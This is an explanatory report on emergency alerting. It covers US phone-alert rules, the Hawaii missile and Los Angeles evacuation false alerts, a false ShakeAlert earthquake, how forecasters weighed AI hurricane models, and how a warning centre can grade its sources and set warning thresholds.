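The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order and a set of proposals from the federal communications regulator, describes the length limits at this last step. A message can have up to 360 characters, and the networks must also transmit a version of at most 90 for old equipment. The county's short version might read: "Flood likely by 6 AM, Mill St and Quay Rd. Leave now, go to high school. Avoid Bridge St." That is 89 characters, which leaves no room to mention the campsite. The FCC proposes to retire the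 90-character version.

Networks must deliver the alert to the whole target area and no more than a tenth of a mile (160 metres) beyond it. The rule makes exceptions for older phones and networks, and for phones with location services turned off, so some people outside the target area will also get the alert.

Mobile networks differ in how often they repeat an alert. In letters to the FCC in 2021, AT&T said it repeated alerts every 60 seconds, while Verizon said it repeated them once, after a minute. A lorry driver who enters the valley at 03:00 might therefore get the warning on one network and not on another. The FCC wants networks to keep alerting people who enter the area until the emergency ends.

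### A 30% chance does not reach the phones

American phone alerts must meet a minimum grade in each of the three fields. The early specification let through only messages marked Immediate or Expected, Extreme or Severe, and Observed or Likely. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) applies the same test to "Imminent Threat" alerts, the class that covers floods and fires. The text on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 11 February 2026, is the same in substance. The regulation defines Likely as a probability "greater than 50 percent", without the "about" in the international standard. The FCC's June 2026 proposals would not change this test.

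If the model's figure were 30% instead, the correct certainty code would be Possible, and the county could not send a phone alert for that event, however many people would drown. Each of the three grades has its own minimum, so extreme severity cannot make up for low certainty. A 60% chance of five deaths therefore passes the test while a 30% chance of 100 deaths fails it, even though the expected toll in the second case is ten times higher (30 deaths against three).

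A decent argument for the rule is that false flood alerts give people a reason to turn off alerts on their phones, and those who do will miss the next one. Americans can turn off every kind of phone alert except the National Alert, which the president or FEMA issues. Whether 50% is the right threshold depends on the mathematics of warning thresholds.

The county also cannot avoid the rule by choosing another class of alert. The regulations provide for a "Public Safety Message", but officials may send one only in connection with an alert of another class, according to the text at FindLaw.

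At 30%, the duty officer can still text residents who have signed up for local messages, send a patrol to the campsite, wake the staff who would open the shelter, and prepare an evacuation alert in case the next model run is worse. The early specification sets no minimum certainty for radio and television alerts, though few people would hear one at 2 a.m.

She can also look for a more probable event that calls for action, because Certainty applies to whatever event the message names. If 40 of the 50 runs show flooding at the campsite and the riverside road, that flood has an 80% chance, and an alert to the people there can be marked Likely. The text can add that water may also come over the wall. This is legitimate as long as the alert goes to the people threatened by the likelier flood. Marking the 30% event as Likely to get it through would be false, and every app and control room that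 sorts alerts by their codes would treat the event as more probable than it is.

Forecasters already use the codes more loosely than the definitions allow. Tornado warnings in the United States go to phones even though about 70% of them turn out to be false alarms. Forecasters have good reasons to warn at such odds, but under the 50% rule they have no honest way to report those odds in the certainty field.

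### Changing and withdrawing an alert

At 03:10 a new model run predicts that the flood will arrive earlier, at 05:15. The officer sends an Update message, which refers to the first alert by its sender, identifier and time, and replaces it. If the rain stops and the danger passes, she sends a Cancel message with the same kind of reference.

Cancelling an alert does less than the term suggests, as Hawaii's emergency agency learned on 13 January 2018 after telling the whole state to take shelter from a ballistic missile that did not exist. Wiley (2018), an FCC attorney, reported the investigators' findings to the commissioners in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

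A supervisor had started an unannounced drill at the change of shift by playing the officers a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal reported hearing that sentence but not the words "exercise, exercise, exercise". The officer then chose the live missile template from a menu that also listed the test templates. The software showed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and didn't display the alert text again. The agency's rules didn't require a second person to agree, and the alert went out at 8:07.

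The agency's director told the governor within two minutes that the alert was false. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmissions but sent nothing to people who had already read it. Staff posted a correction on social media at 8:20. They had no correction ready for phones, and at 8:30 they called FEMA to discuss which event code to use, which took 45 seconds. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. FEMA later said that Hawaii had been authorized to retract alerts since 2012 and hadn't needed FEMA's approval (McAvoy and Jones, 2018, *FEMA says Hawaii didn't need approval to retract missile alert*).

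The codes also make corrections awkward. CAP has an urgency grade, Past, for a danger that is over, but only alerts graded Immediate or Expected can pass the phone test, so an all-clear graded Past would fail. A Public Safety Message may fit better, since officials can send it in connection with the alert it corrects. A warning centre should decide beforehand how it will send a correction and keep the text on file. Hawaii's agency has since written a correction template and now requires two authorised officers to validate every alert and test.

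### Ten million people instead of one neighbourhood

An alert in Los Angeles County went to far too many people, although officials there made no comparable mistake. On 9 January 2025, while several large fires were burning, they wrote an evacuation warning for people near the new Kenneth Fire. At 3:56 p.m. the warning went to the whole county, which has nearly 10 million residents.

The software had failed to upload the outline of the evacuation area to the federal system, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025). Genasys, the software's maker, suspected a network disruption. The software did not warn the operators that the outline was missing. The message probably went through anyway because the early gateway specification requires every alert to include a county code but not an outline.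 An alert that loses its outline is therefore still valid and covers the county.

The wording made the problem worse because the alert announced an evacuation warning "in your area" without naming a place, as quoted in Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025). People in Long Beach, far from the fire, could not tell from the text that it wasn't for them. Naming the neighbourhood would have limited the harm even after the software failed.

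According to the congressman, the county cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. For days afterwards, some phones received old alerts again. In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) passed on an early explanation that phone masts were sending stored messages as their power came back. The congressman's report, published six weeks later, rejected this explanation and attributed the repeats to overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers. The FCC now proposes a universal identifier so phones can recognise and block duplicates.

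Genasys has added a prompt to notify the operator when an alert will go county-wide. That helps, but Hawaii's software also had a prompt, and the officer clicked "yes". A stronger design would show how many people the alert would reach, for example "You selected an area with 3,200 residents. The message at the gateway covers 410,000." The second figure has to come from the message the gateway received, because the operators in Los Angeles had selected the right area and would have seen nothing wrong on their own map. The screen should also display the final text, use different colours for live alerts and tests, and block sending if the two areas differ. The area comparison is a proposal, but Wiley found that other agencies' software already distinguished tests by colour or watermark.

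AI makes it more important for a second person to check each alert. A program that drafts the text and draws the warning area saves the duty officer perhaps ten minutes, but she then approves work she hasn't done herself. The Hawaii investigators made a similar criticism of ready-made templates, which let an officer click through without concentrating on the text.

### Forged alerts

Real officials sent both of these false alerts using valid credentials, so securing a system against impostors does not rule out false alerts.

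The main protection against impostors is the digital signature. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the message and encrypts it with a private key that only the sender holds. The recipient checks the result with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message. CAP makes signatures optional, and OASIS says software must not reject a signed alert merely because it cannot verify the signature. IPAWS requires signatures, but American broadcasters may air a CAP alert without one and need only reject alerts whose signatures are invalid. In June 2026 the FCC proposed requiring them to reject unsigned alerts too.

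Signatures cannot stop an attacker who takes control of a station's audio on its way to the transmitter, because the attacker doesn't need to forge a CAP message. In late 2025 intruders did this through poorly protected equipment at several American radio stations and played alert tones, followed in some cases by a racist song. The FCC has responded with basic rules for broadcasters on passwords, software updates and firewalls.

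The flood model's reports need signatures too, because someone who can't send an alert directly may still persuade the duty officer to send one by faking a report. A signature shows her that the report came from the county's model, but not whether the gauge was working.

### Cameras that report and people who decide

California's wildfire cameras are a large working example of this division of labour. ALERTCalifornia, a programme run by the University of California San Diego, has more than 1,200 cameras, according to Security Today's *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection* (2026). AI software searches the pictures for smoke and notifies emergency command centres of anything that may need investigation. According to ALERTCalifornia, only authorised and trained staff can use the tool. They look at the live picture and decide whether to send engines. CAL FIRE, the state's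 fire agency, has had the tool in all 21 of its dispatch centres since September 2023, according to the California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program*.

The Office of Governor Newsom's *ICYMI* (2023) describes how a CAL FIRE battalion chief received a text message shortly before 3 a.m. one night in August 2023 saying that the system had a confirmed anomaly in his area. The public received no alert at that stage. If the AI is wrong, a professional loses a few minutes or, at worst, a fire engine makes an unnecessary trip, so the software can report faint signs of smoke that would not justify evacuating a town.

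The published results are encouraging but incomplete. CAL FIRE told CBS News that the AI had detected 40% of fires since 10 July 2023 before anyone called 911. Counts from that summer differ. The governor's office said the AI found 77 fires first, while the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported 128 incidents in nearly two months. "Incidents" may include more than wildfires, or the counts may have different end dates. None of these figures shows how often the AI raised a false alarm, because the 40% is a share of fires, not of alerts, and neither count came with a false-alarm rate.

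Government Technology reported that the software sometimes raises false alarms because it can mistake dust storms and clouds for smoke, and that its developers had to train it to ignore steam from geothermal fields in Sonoma County. The AI saves little time in cities, because residents with phones report fires almost as soon as they start.

### Too many reports

The system processes more than 7 million images a day, according to Microsoft. As an illustration, if the software wrongly detected smoke in one image in 100,000, it would raise 70 false alarms a day, or about three for each of the 21 dispatch centres. At one in 10,000, each centre would get about 33 a day, more than one an hour, which could wear out the people who have to check them.

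Floods and storms add another difficulty because many detectors may report the same event at once. On the night of the flood, the county's model, two commercial flood services and a dozen gauges might all send reports within five minutes, just as residents begin to call. Hawaii's agency had a similar problem in 2018, when so many people called that some couldn't get through.

CAP's incident field lets software group messages about the same flood, and an Update message replaces its predecessor, so the duty officer can see one changing entry instead of 20 separate ones. Grouping is harder when one company calls the event a "flash flood" and another calls it "high water". OASIS's draft *Event Terms List* (2025) provides shared codes that senders can include beside their local names for events.

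A county could add its own rules, such as accepting automated reports only from registered senders, allowing each sender one open report per incident, and reviewing any sender whose reports are usually wrong. Automated reports should go to a queue separate from the emergency phone line. The software should group extra reports rather than delete them, because a sudden burst may be the first sign of a real disaster. It should also show which reports depend on the same gauge, so that staff do not mistake copies of one reading for independent confirmation.

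### When the duty officer does not answer

The duty officer in the example picked up her phone after two minutes. In Kerr County the coordinator was asleep, and the dispatcher had to find a supervisor.

Los Angeles County had plenty of staff awake during the fires of January 2025, but evacuation orders for some parts of Altadena came long after houses had burned down, according to an Associated Press analysis in Carrier Management (2025). McChrystal Group's *Los Angeles Windstorm and Fire Event Alert and Evacuations After Action Review* attributes the problems with alerts and evacuations to gaps in decision authority and unclear procedures, combined with a shortage of resources. Faster detection would not have fixed those problems. A county needs to decide in advance who may approve an alert at night and what happens if that person does not respond.

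The rule below is a proposal for a flood with about four hours' notice. Parts of it already exist in California.

| Time | Step | Existing practice or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 02:04 | The system texts and calls the duty officer, who has five minutes to respond. | CAL FIRE staff already get automated texts. The time limit is a proposal. |
| 02:09 | It calls a second officer and keeps trying the first. | Proposal. |
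| 02:14 | It passes the report to a staffed 24-hour desk, whose senior person may send an alert that the county has written in advance. | Los Angeles County has a 24-hour watch centre that issues alerts on request. The power to act without a request is a proposal. |
| 02:20 | It passes the report to the state warning centre, which may send the alert for the county. | California's centre can send alerts in all 58 counties. The automatic handover is a proposal. |
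| 15 minutes after anyone responds | That person must have approved the alert, rejected it or asked for a specific piece of evidence. Otherwise the report moves on. | Proposal. |

The state centre sent Los Angeles County's phone alerts from 10 January 2025, the day after the mistaken alert, until the county returned to its own software on 30 January. The county still chose the area and wording, and the centre waited for the county's confirmation before sending each alert. Acting for a county that nobody can reach would be a new power, which the state and its counties would have to agree on in writing.

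Hawaii's requirement for two officers can conflict with a rule about speed. In a staffed centre, a colleague can check an alert in about a minute. A small county with one officer on call at home could use the state centre as the second reader. If the second reader doesn't answer within five minutes, the officer should be free to send the prepared alert alone, since its text and area have already had a second check.

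The flood model should never, by itself, issue a public alert in the county's name, order an evacuation, enlarge an area that an official has approved, cancel an alert or announce that the danger has passed. At its height, the flood in Valencia destroyed the gauge in the Poyo ravine. Software that treated the missing readings as a sign of a falling river could have announced that the danger had passed and sent people back into the water.

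Authorities can authorize automatic alerts in advance for hazards that leave no time to ask for approval. OASIS's standard describes tsunami sirens on a beach that sound when a network of sensors agrees. This flood gives four hours' notice, so the duty officer's silence should never count as approval. If no one in the chain of contacts answers, the software should keep calling them and also call the nearest fire station and police patrol, who can knock on doors while it tries to reach someone authorized to send the alert.

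## How can a system judge and show how far its sources can be trusted?

The flood model estimated a 72% chance that water would come over the wall, and the duty officer spent most of the next 20 minutes checking whether to trust that estimate. Her task would have been harder if the screen had shown "confidence: 72%", because "confidence" could mean three different things.

It could mean the hazard probability, the source confidence (trust in the gauges and rainfall data) or the margin of error around the 72%. If the model's 50 runs were independent samples, 36 floods among them would fit a true chance of about 58% to 83%. Any fault the runs share would widen that range.

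Suppose a forecast puts the chance of a flood at 72%, but is worthless if the bridge gauge has jammed, and that the chance without the forecast is 5%. If the duty officer thinks the gauge is as likely to have jammed as not, she should put the overall probability at 0.5 × 72% + 0.5 × 5%, or 38.5%. On another night, working gauges and a weaker storm might also produce 38.5%, but the officer should act differently. On the first night, she should look at the bridge camera, which will move the figure to about 72% or about 5% within a minute. On the second, the camera will only confirm the gauge reading, so she has to decide on the odds she has. If the screen shows only the combined number, she can't tell from it whether a check is worth making. It would be better to show "72% if the bridge gauge is working", with the condition of the gauge beside it.

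### Two schemes that keep them apart

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gave its authors separate scales for likelihood and confidence in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The likelihood scale covers the probability of an outcome and runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) through "about as likely as not" (33–66%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). The confidence scale has five grades, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. The note says that confidence should not be interpreted as a probability.

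Some of its rules would suit a flood centre well. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. When one finding depends on another, they should judge the certainty of each separately, as in "72% if the bridge gauge is working". They also have to give a traceable account of the evidence behind each judgement.

The IPCC's rule is to give a probability only when confidence in it is high or very high, and otherwise to make a weaker statement. Following this rule would be dangerous in an early warning system. A duty officer with one doubtful gauge still needs a number, because a blank screen could be taken to mean that the river is quiet. The system should show the number and state that the evidence for it is poor. It should also avoid using "likely" without a number, because the word means at least 66% to the IPCC and more than about 50% in the Common Alerting Protocol's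 certainty field.

Intelligence services grade the source and the information separately. Valentina Dragos reproduced the definitions from a 2003 NATO standard in a post to a research forum.

| Grade | Reliability of the source | Grade | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
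| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2, where the letter rates the source and the number rates the report. If nobody can judge whether the source's next report is true, that report gets B6. The F grade, for sources whose reliability can't be judged, is useful for AI because it covers a flood model with no record on a river, however well the model has done elsewhere. It also covers a stranger who phones to say that the campsite is under water. If an unrelated caller reports the same thing, the information can rise to F1, because the report has been confirmed even though the centre still knows nothing about either caller.

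The scheme marks information as doubtful or improbable when it conflicts with an established pattern. This weakness matters more for disasters than for spying, because disasters break established patterns. The flow in Valencia's Poyo ravine rose nearly sixtyfold between two e-mails, and a strict grader would have marked the second figure "improbable" even though it was the most important reading of the day. A flood centre should check a startling reading at once.

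In practice, analysts also tend to give matching grades such as A1, B2 and C3, so the letter effectively decides the number. Scales of probability and confidence have the same problem. The National Intelligence University, a US government institution, explains that the two are hard to tell apart because the same factors matter for both, and that intelligence agencies define confidence levels differently. They can also contradict each other. Nobody can sensibly hold that a flood is 99% certain and also have low confidence in that figure, because 99% leaves almost no room for error. A forecast can avoid the contradiction by stating its condition, for example that the chance of a flood is 99% if the gauge is right, but that the gauge may be unreliable.

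Both schemes emphasize independence. The IPCC note calls evidence most robust when several independent lines of evidence agree, and the NATO standard reserves grade 1 for information that certainly comes from a separate source. If an analyst can't guarantee that the information is independent, the best grade it can get is 2. A false earthquake warning in the United States shows why this limit makes sense.

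### Five stations and an earthquake that never happened

ShakeAlert is the automatic earthquake warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington. It uses seismometers to detect an earthquake in progress and warns people who may have a few seconds before the shaking reaches them. It also takes data from Nevada, because people in California can feel Nevada earthquakes.

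At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, the ShakeAlert system issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that had not happened, 14 miles (23 km) east of Carson City, Nevada. According to its automatic summary (ShakeAlert, 2025), moderate shaking would reach the city in about seven seconds. The alert went out through Wireless Emergency Alerts, the MyShake app and the alert functions built into phones, and it reached phones as far away as San Francisco. At least one television station reported the earthquake as news. *USGS confirms false 5.9 quake reported in Nevada* (Phan, 2025) describes how the USGS website showed it on a map, centred on the town of Dayton. USGS soon cancelled the alert and took the entry down.

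That day, officials thought that something had probably moved the ground. At least four stations had detected motion, and Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, said something may have happened "out in the field", according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. The inference was natural, since one seismometer can easily go wrong but four at once suggest a real event. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), five members of Congress from California asked USGS why several stations would report shaking when none had occurred.

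A week after the false earthquake alert, scientists had traced part of the problem to a faulty power system at one Nevada station, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025). Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab, which helps run ShakeAlert, told Graff that the station had caused data transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data. Operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations.

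USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), published on 13 January, gave preliminary findings on all five stations that contributed to the false alert. Three produced false readings because of a single communications fault between Reno and the data processing centres. The fourth had a broken seismometer. The fifth was in a city and reacted unusually strongly to local noise, which often affects urban stations. USGS conceded that ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals had been insufficient.

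Lux said this was the system's first mistaken warning since public alerts began in October 2019. The MyShake team counted more than 170 real alerts over the same period.

### Why agreement can mislead

A hypothetical example shows how much the shared fault matters. Suppose five stations each give a false reading in 1% of minutes, and they fail independently. The chance that all five are wrong in the same minute is 0.01 to the power of 5, or one in ten billion, which is about once in 19,000 years.

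Now suppose that three of them send their data over one link, which garbles all three in one minute out of every thousand. The other two still fail separately, so the chance of five false readings becomes 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million. That is a thousand times the chance if all five failed separately, and it would happen about once in 19 years.

The shared link affects what the operator should believe more than it may seem, because big earthquakes are also rare. Suppose an earthquake of this size strikes the area once in ten million minutes and always triggers all five stations. If the stations were independent, there would be about 1,000 real five-station alerts for every false one. With the shared link, real and false alerts would be about equally common. The operator would see the same five readings whether or not the stations shared a link.

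Adding more stations on the same link would not help. The software could instead count the three linked stations as one and wait for two more stations on separate links. The chance of false agreement would then fall to one in 100 billion (0.001 × 0.01⁴). The software would need a record of which stations share power, communications and processing, and someone would have to keep it current.

Waiting for more stations to confirm an earthquake, however, uses up warning time. A real earthquake struck the same region on 9 December 2024, and the system estimated its magnitude at 5.7, then 5.8. According to ShakeAlert (2024), the system sent its first message 16 seconds after the earthquake began, and its final message, 20 seconds later, drew on 31 stations. The false alert never drew on more than five stations. A count that stops growing is a strong sign of a fault, but 20 seconds is longer than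 the entire warning Carson City would have had. A quicker check is whether working stations near the supposed epicentre have recorded no shaking when they should have. USGS says it is changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping the alerts fast.

A river that will peak in four hours leaves time for both checks.

### How forecasters weighed an AI model during Hurricane Melissa

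Weather models can share faults too, and these are harder to find than a bad link. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in live forecasting in 2025, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). One was Google DeepMind's experimental ensemble of 50 forecasts. The Center publishes its reasoning with each forecast, so anyone can see how its staff weighed the model as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica.

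On the afternoon of 23 October, Melissa was a lopsided tropical storm with winds of 45 mph (72 km/h). All 50 of Google's forecasts predicted that it would become a major hurricane, Category 3 or stronger. The forecaster on duty, Philippe Papin, accepted this and predicted Category 4. He was more careful about the track, because Google's average track had abruptly moved since that morning from the northeast side of the range of models to the southwest side, while two regional hurricane models had shifted further north and east. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), Papin took these conflicting shifts as a sign of uncertainty and moved the official track only slightly.

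By the morning of 25 October, about three days before landfall, roughly 40 of the 50 forecasts reached Category 5. Papin kept his forecast at the top of Category 4. He explained in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was not ready to go higher "given the track uncertainty". For the track, he gave weight to Google's model and the European Centre's AI model because they had been the most accurate that season. He set aside the main American global model, which had been an outlier since the storm formed.

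Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October at Category 5 with winds of 160 knots (about 185 mph), which tied the Atlantic record for a landfall. Reinhart, a forecaster at the Center, reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that the Center had predicted a Category 5 landfall nearly three days ahead, so Papin's hesitation can't have caused a delay of more than a few hours. Reinhart also reports that Google's model predicted the track as well as the official forecast or slightly better. The official intensity forecast beat every model up to four days ahead, so the forecasters had improved on the models by weighing them instead of copying the best one.

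Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026) says the model predicted a Category 5 landfall with "80% confidence" five days ahead and near 100% three days ahead. But at about three days, Papin's count was still 40 of 50 forecasts, or 80%, and it included any forecast that reached Category 5 at some point, even if the storm weakened before landfall. The two accounts agree only if Google's higher figure comes from a later run. "Confidence" here seems to mean the share of forecasts with that outcome, which is a hazard probability. The Center's confidence in the model came instead from months of comparing its forecasts with what storms then did.

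### Track record

Forecasters measure a model's past accuracy by its skill, the percentage by which its error is smaller than that of a simple baseline. The Center's baseline for tracks predicts a storm's path using only its current motion and how past storms moved. If the baseline misses by 200 nautical miles and the model by 60, the model's skill is 100 × (200 − 60) / 200, or 70%.

By this measure, Google's model slightly beat the Center's official Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 at 12 to 72 hours. By 6 September 2026, its lead had grown to as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science officer, maintains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast is more skilful than any single model. That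 claim is hard to reconcile with these track figures. His warning against judging a model by one storm is more convincing.

A source's good record on one quantity is also weak evidence that it can be trusted on another. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre's AI model did better than its traditional model on hurricane tracks in 2025 but showed basically no skill on intensity. *Hurricane Melissa*, by Magnusson and Prates of the Centre, reports that the Centre's AI ensemble completely missed that storm's rapid strengthening. Anyone who trusted it on wind speed because it had been right about tracks would have expected a much weaker storm. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 season, but so far it works only on the single forecast, not the ensemble.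 Such a source needs a separate A-to-F grade for each quantity, and preferably for each lead time and region, instead of one overall grade.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the lowest track errors, but its predicted track jumped about between runs, while the official forecast moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the scores, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A forecast that reverses every six hours is of little use to an official who has to order an evacuation, so a warning centre's screen should show the last few runs alongside the newest.

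### Agreement between models

AI models and physics-based models often complement each other because, as Hogsett argues, they work differently and so make different kinds of error, but they can also make the same error. Magnusson and Prates found that for Melissa, the European Centre's AI ensemble and its physics-based ensemble both turned the storm north too early, which put the threat too far east. The most likely reason is that both start from the Centre's own estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. However, both ensembles also had a wide spread, which indicated that the track was uncertain.

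The Center's best-known way of combining models, the Corrected Consensus Approach, weights each model by its past performance and tries to correct its biases. Shared errors matter here too, as a simpler example with two unbiased models shows. One has a typical error of 50 miles and the other 100. If their errors are independent, the best average gives the better model 80% of the weight and the weaker one 20%, which reduces the typical error to about 45 miles. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the weaker model is zero. Its agreement with the better model then adds nothing to the forecast, even though it would look like support on the screen.

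### Events outside the training data

Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that Google's model learns only from history. Such a model may fail on events more extreme than any in its records.

Melissa is a weaker test of this than it seems. Google trained its model on global weather data and on nearly 5,000 cyclones from the past 45 years, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *This impressive AI model predicted Hurricane Melissa’s perilous growth*. The Atlantic had far fewer cyclones than that, so the data must cover other oceans, where some storms have been even stronger. A storm of Melissa's strength was therefore a record for Jamaica but not new to the model. Franklin suspects that the extra cyclone data explain why Google's model forecasts hurricanes better than other AI models do.

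The glacier collapse in Nepal in August 2026 is a harder case. A model trained on how rivers respond to rain has no basis for predicting a surge of ice and rock on a dry day. Ensemble spread won't reveal the problem, because every run lacks the same information. Software can at least compare each forecast with the training record and alert the officer when the predicted level is higher than any in that record. It can't do the same for a cause that is missing from its data, which is one reason to keep listening to people who can see the valley.

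### Reports from the public

Phone calls from further up that valley saved lives in Nepal. Residents may notice a flood before any gauge does, and they also notice things no gauge measures, such as a blocked culvert. Their reports can also expose a false alarm. If five seismometers show strong shaking under Dayton and nobody in Dayton has felt anything, the seismometers are probably wrong. But people's reports take a minute or two to arrive, which is too long to delay an earthquake alert.

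The number of reports is a poor measure of how far they can be trusted. Suppose the flood centre finds 40 messages about water in Mill Street: 31 share one video, six repeat a local radio bulletin, and three are calls from different houses. The radio station got its story from the county, which got it from the flood model. The centre therefore has at most four sources independent of the model, and if it used the six radio messages to support the model, it would be counting the model's own output as evidence. Software can quickly group identical and slightly altered images, but tracing a rumour to its origin usually takes a person, who can ask each caller whether they saw the water themselves.

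A real picture may be old or come from another town. A checker can search for earlier copies and compare the shop signs, weather and light with what the street should look like now. AI has also made fake pictures easy to produce. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in northwest England, a picture spread online that appeared to show a damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until staff had inspected the bridge and found it sound. The picture was probably AI-generated. Stopping the trains for an hour or two was still sensible, because an inspection could settle the question and a collapsed bridge could have killed people.

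Software for detecting AI images flags some real photos and misses some generated ones. A missing digital record of where a photo came from proves little, since many platforms remove such records. Evidence from outside the picture is usually better. The centre can check its own camera, phone a shop in the street, or ask the sender for a second photo from a different angle.

A report from the public, even from a stranger, should be enough to start a check but rarely enough to call off a warning. One street can be dry while the next is flooded, and a photo of a dry street may be a hoax. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that an area is safe, because at 2 a.m. most people are asleep, and the places that flood first may have lost power and phone signal.

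### A sample evidence panel

Here is what the duty officer might see at 02:06 on the night of the flood. The details are invented.

| Source | What it shows | Age | Independence | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County flood model | 36 of 50 runs over the wall by 06:00 | 2 min | Uses the bridge gauge and radar | Trained on few floods this large; population map omits the campsite |
| Bridge gauge | Rising 40 cm an hour | 4 min | Feeds the model and the commercial service | Jammed once last winter |
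| Upstream gauge | Rising at the same rate | 6 min | Own power and radio link; not used by the model | None recorded |
| Weather radar | Heavy rain upstream | 5 min | Feeds the model; separate from both gauges | Underestimates rain behind the ridge |
| Commercial flood service | High water expected | 9 min | Relies on the bridge gauge | No record on this river |
| Bridge camera | Water high, road dry | Live | Separate from all the others | Poor picture in the dark |
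| Two phone callers | Water at the edge of the campsite | 3 and 8 min | Different people, both on the spot | Neither known to the centre |
| 23 online posts | Water across Bridge Street | 40 min | All share one video | Place and date unchecked; camera shows the road dry |

Above the table, the panel should give the hazard probability and the condition it depends on (72% if the bridge gauge is right), the range around it, and how often the river has flooded after similar forecasts. It should then give source confidence in words with a reason, for example "High, because two gauges on separate links agree and the camera images match their readings." It should not combine these into one score.

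The independence column matters most. Three of the eight rows depend on the bridge gauge, so if it jams, the model and the commercial service will also be wrong. The upstream gauge, the camera and the callers would still show that the river was rising. The video adds nothing until someone establishes where and when it was filmed, and the live camera suggests it was filmed on another night.

The table has to be short enough to read in a minute, so the software should combine copies into one row, as it has done with the posts, and put the fastest useful check at the top. If a source stops reporting, as the Poyo gauge did when the flood destroyed it, the software should never remove its row. For example, if the bridge gauge stops reporting at 02:30, its row should stay on the screen with its last reading and the words "no data since 02:30".

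## How likely must a disaster be before a warning goes out?

The duty officer woke the town when the chance of a flood was 72%. If it had been 30%, American rules would have kept her alert off people's phones. Whether a warning is worth sending also depends on how much harm the flood would do and how disruptive moving to safety would be. Forecasters have long used a formula called the cost-loss rule to weigh the disruption against the harm and set the probability at which to warn.

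### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the disaster comes, and prevents a loss of L if it does. Someone who takes the precaution pays C for certain. Someone who does nothing loses L with probability p, which is p × L on average. The precaution is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than C, or:

p > C / L

If a town can salt its roads for $1,000, and a night of frost on unsalted roads costs it $5,000, it should salt whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. On nights when the chance is just over 20%, it will waste the salt almost four times out of five. But over the winter, salt and frost damage together will cost it less than if it salted only when frost was more likely than not.

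The rule needs calibrated probabilities, but raw ensembles often don't provide them. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, compared a European ensemble of 51 forecasts with rainfall in Devon, England. The share of forecasts predicting the heaviest rain overstated how often it fell. A simple correction based on past forecasts and observations reduced losses over the winter of 2013–14.

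Someone also has to know the cost of acting (C) and the loss from not acting (L). Road salt is easy to price, but an evacuation is harder because people lose sleep and wages and sometimes have car accidents. The loss from a flood is also hard to price because it includes deaths.

The rule also assumes the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises to C / (e × L), so salt that prevents half the accidents is worth spreading only when the probability is above 40%. In the town by the river, e falls during the night because fewer people can get out in the time left. An officer who waits for a more certain forecast will therefore need a higher probability to justify the same evacuation.

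### A good detector with mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector raises the alarm on 99% of the days when disaster comes, and by mistake on 1% of quiet days. Disaster comes one day in a thousand. Over 100,000 days, the results would be:

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are true. Quiet days outnumber disasters by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on quiet days is enough to make false alarms far outnumber true ones.

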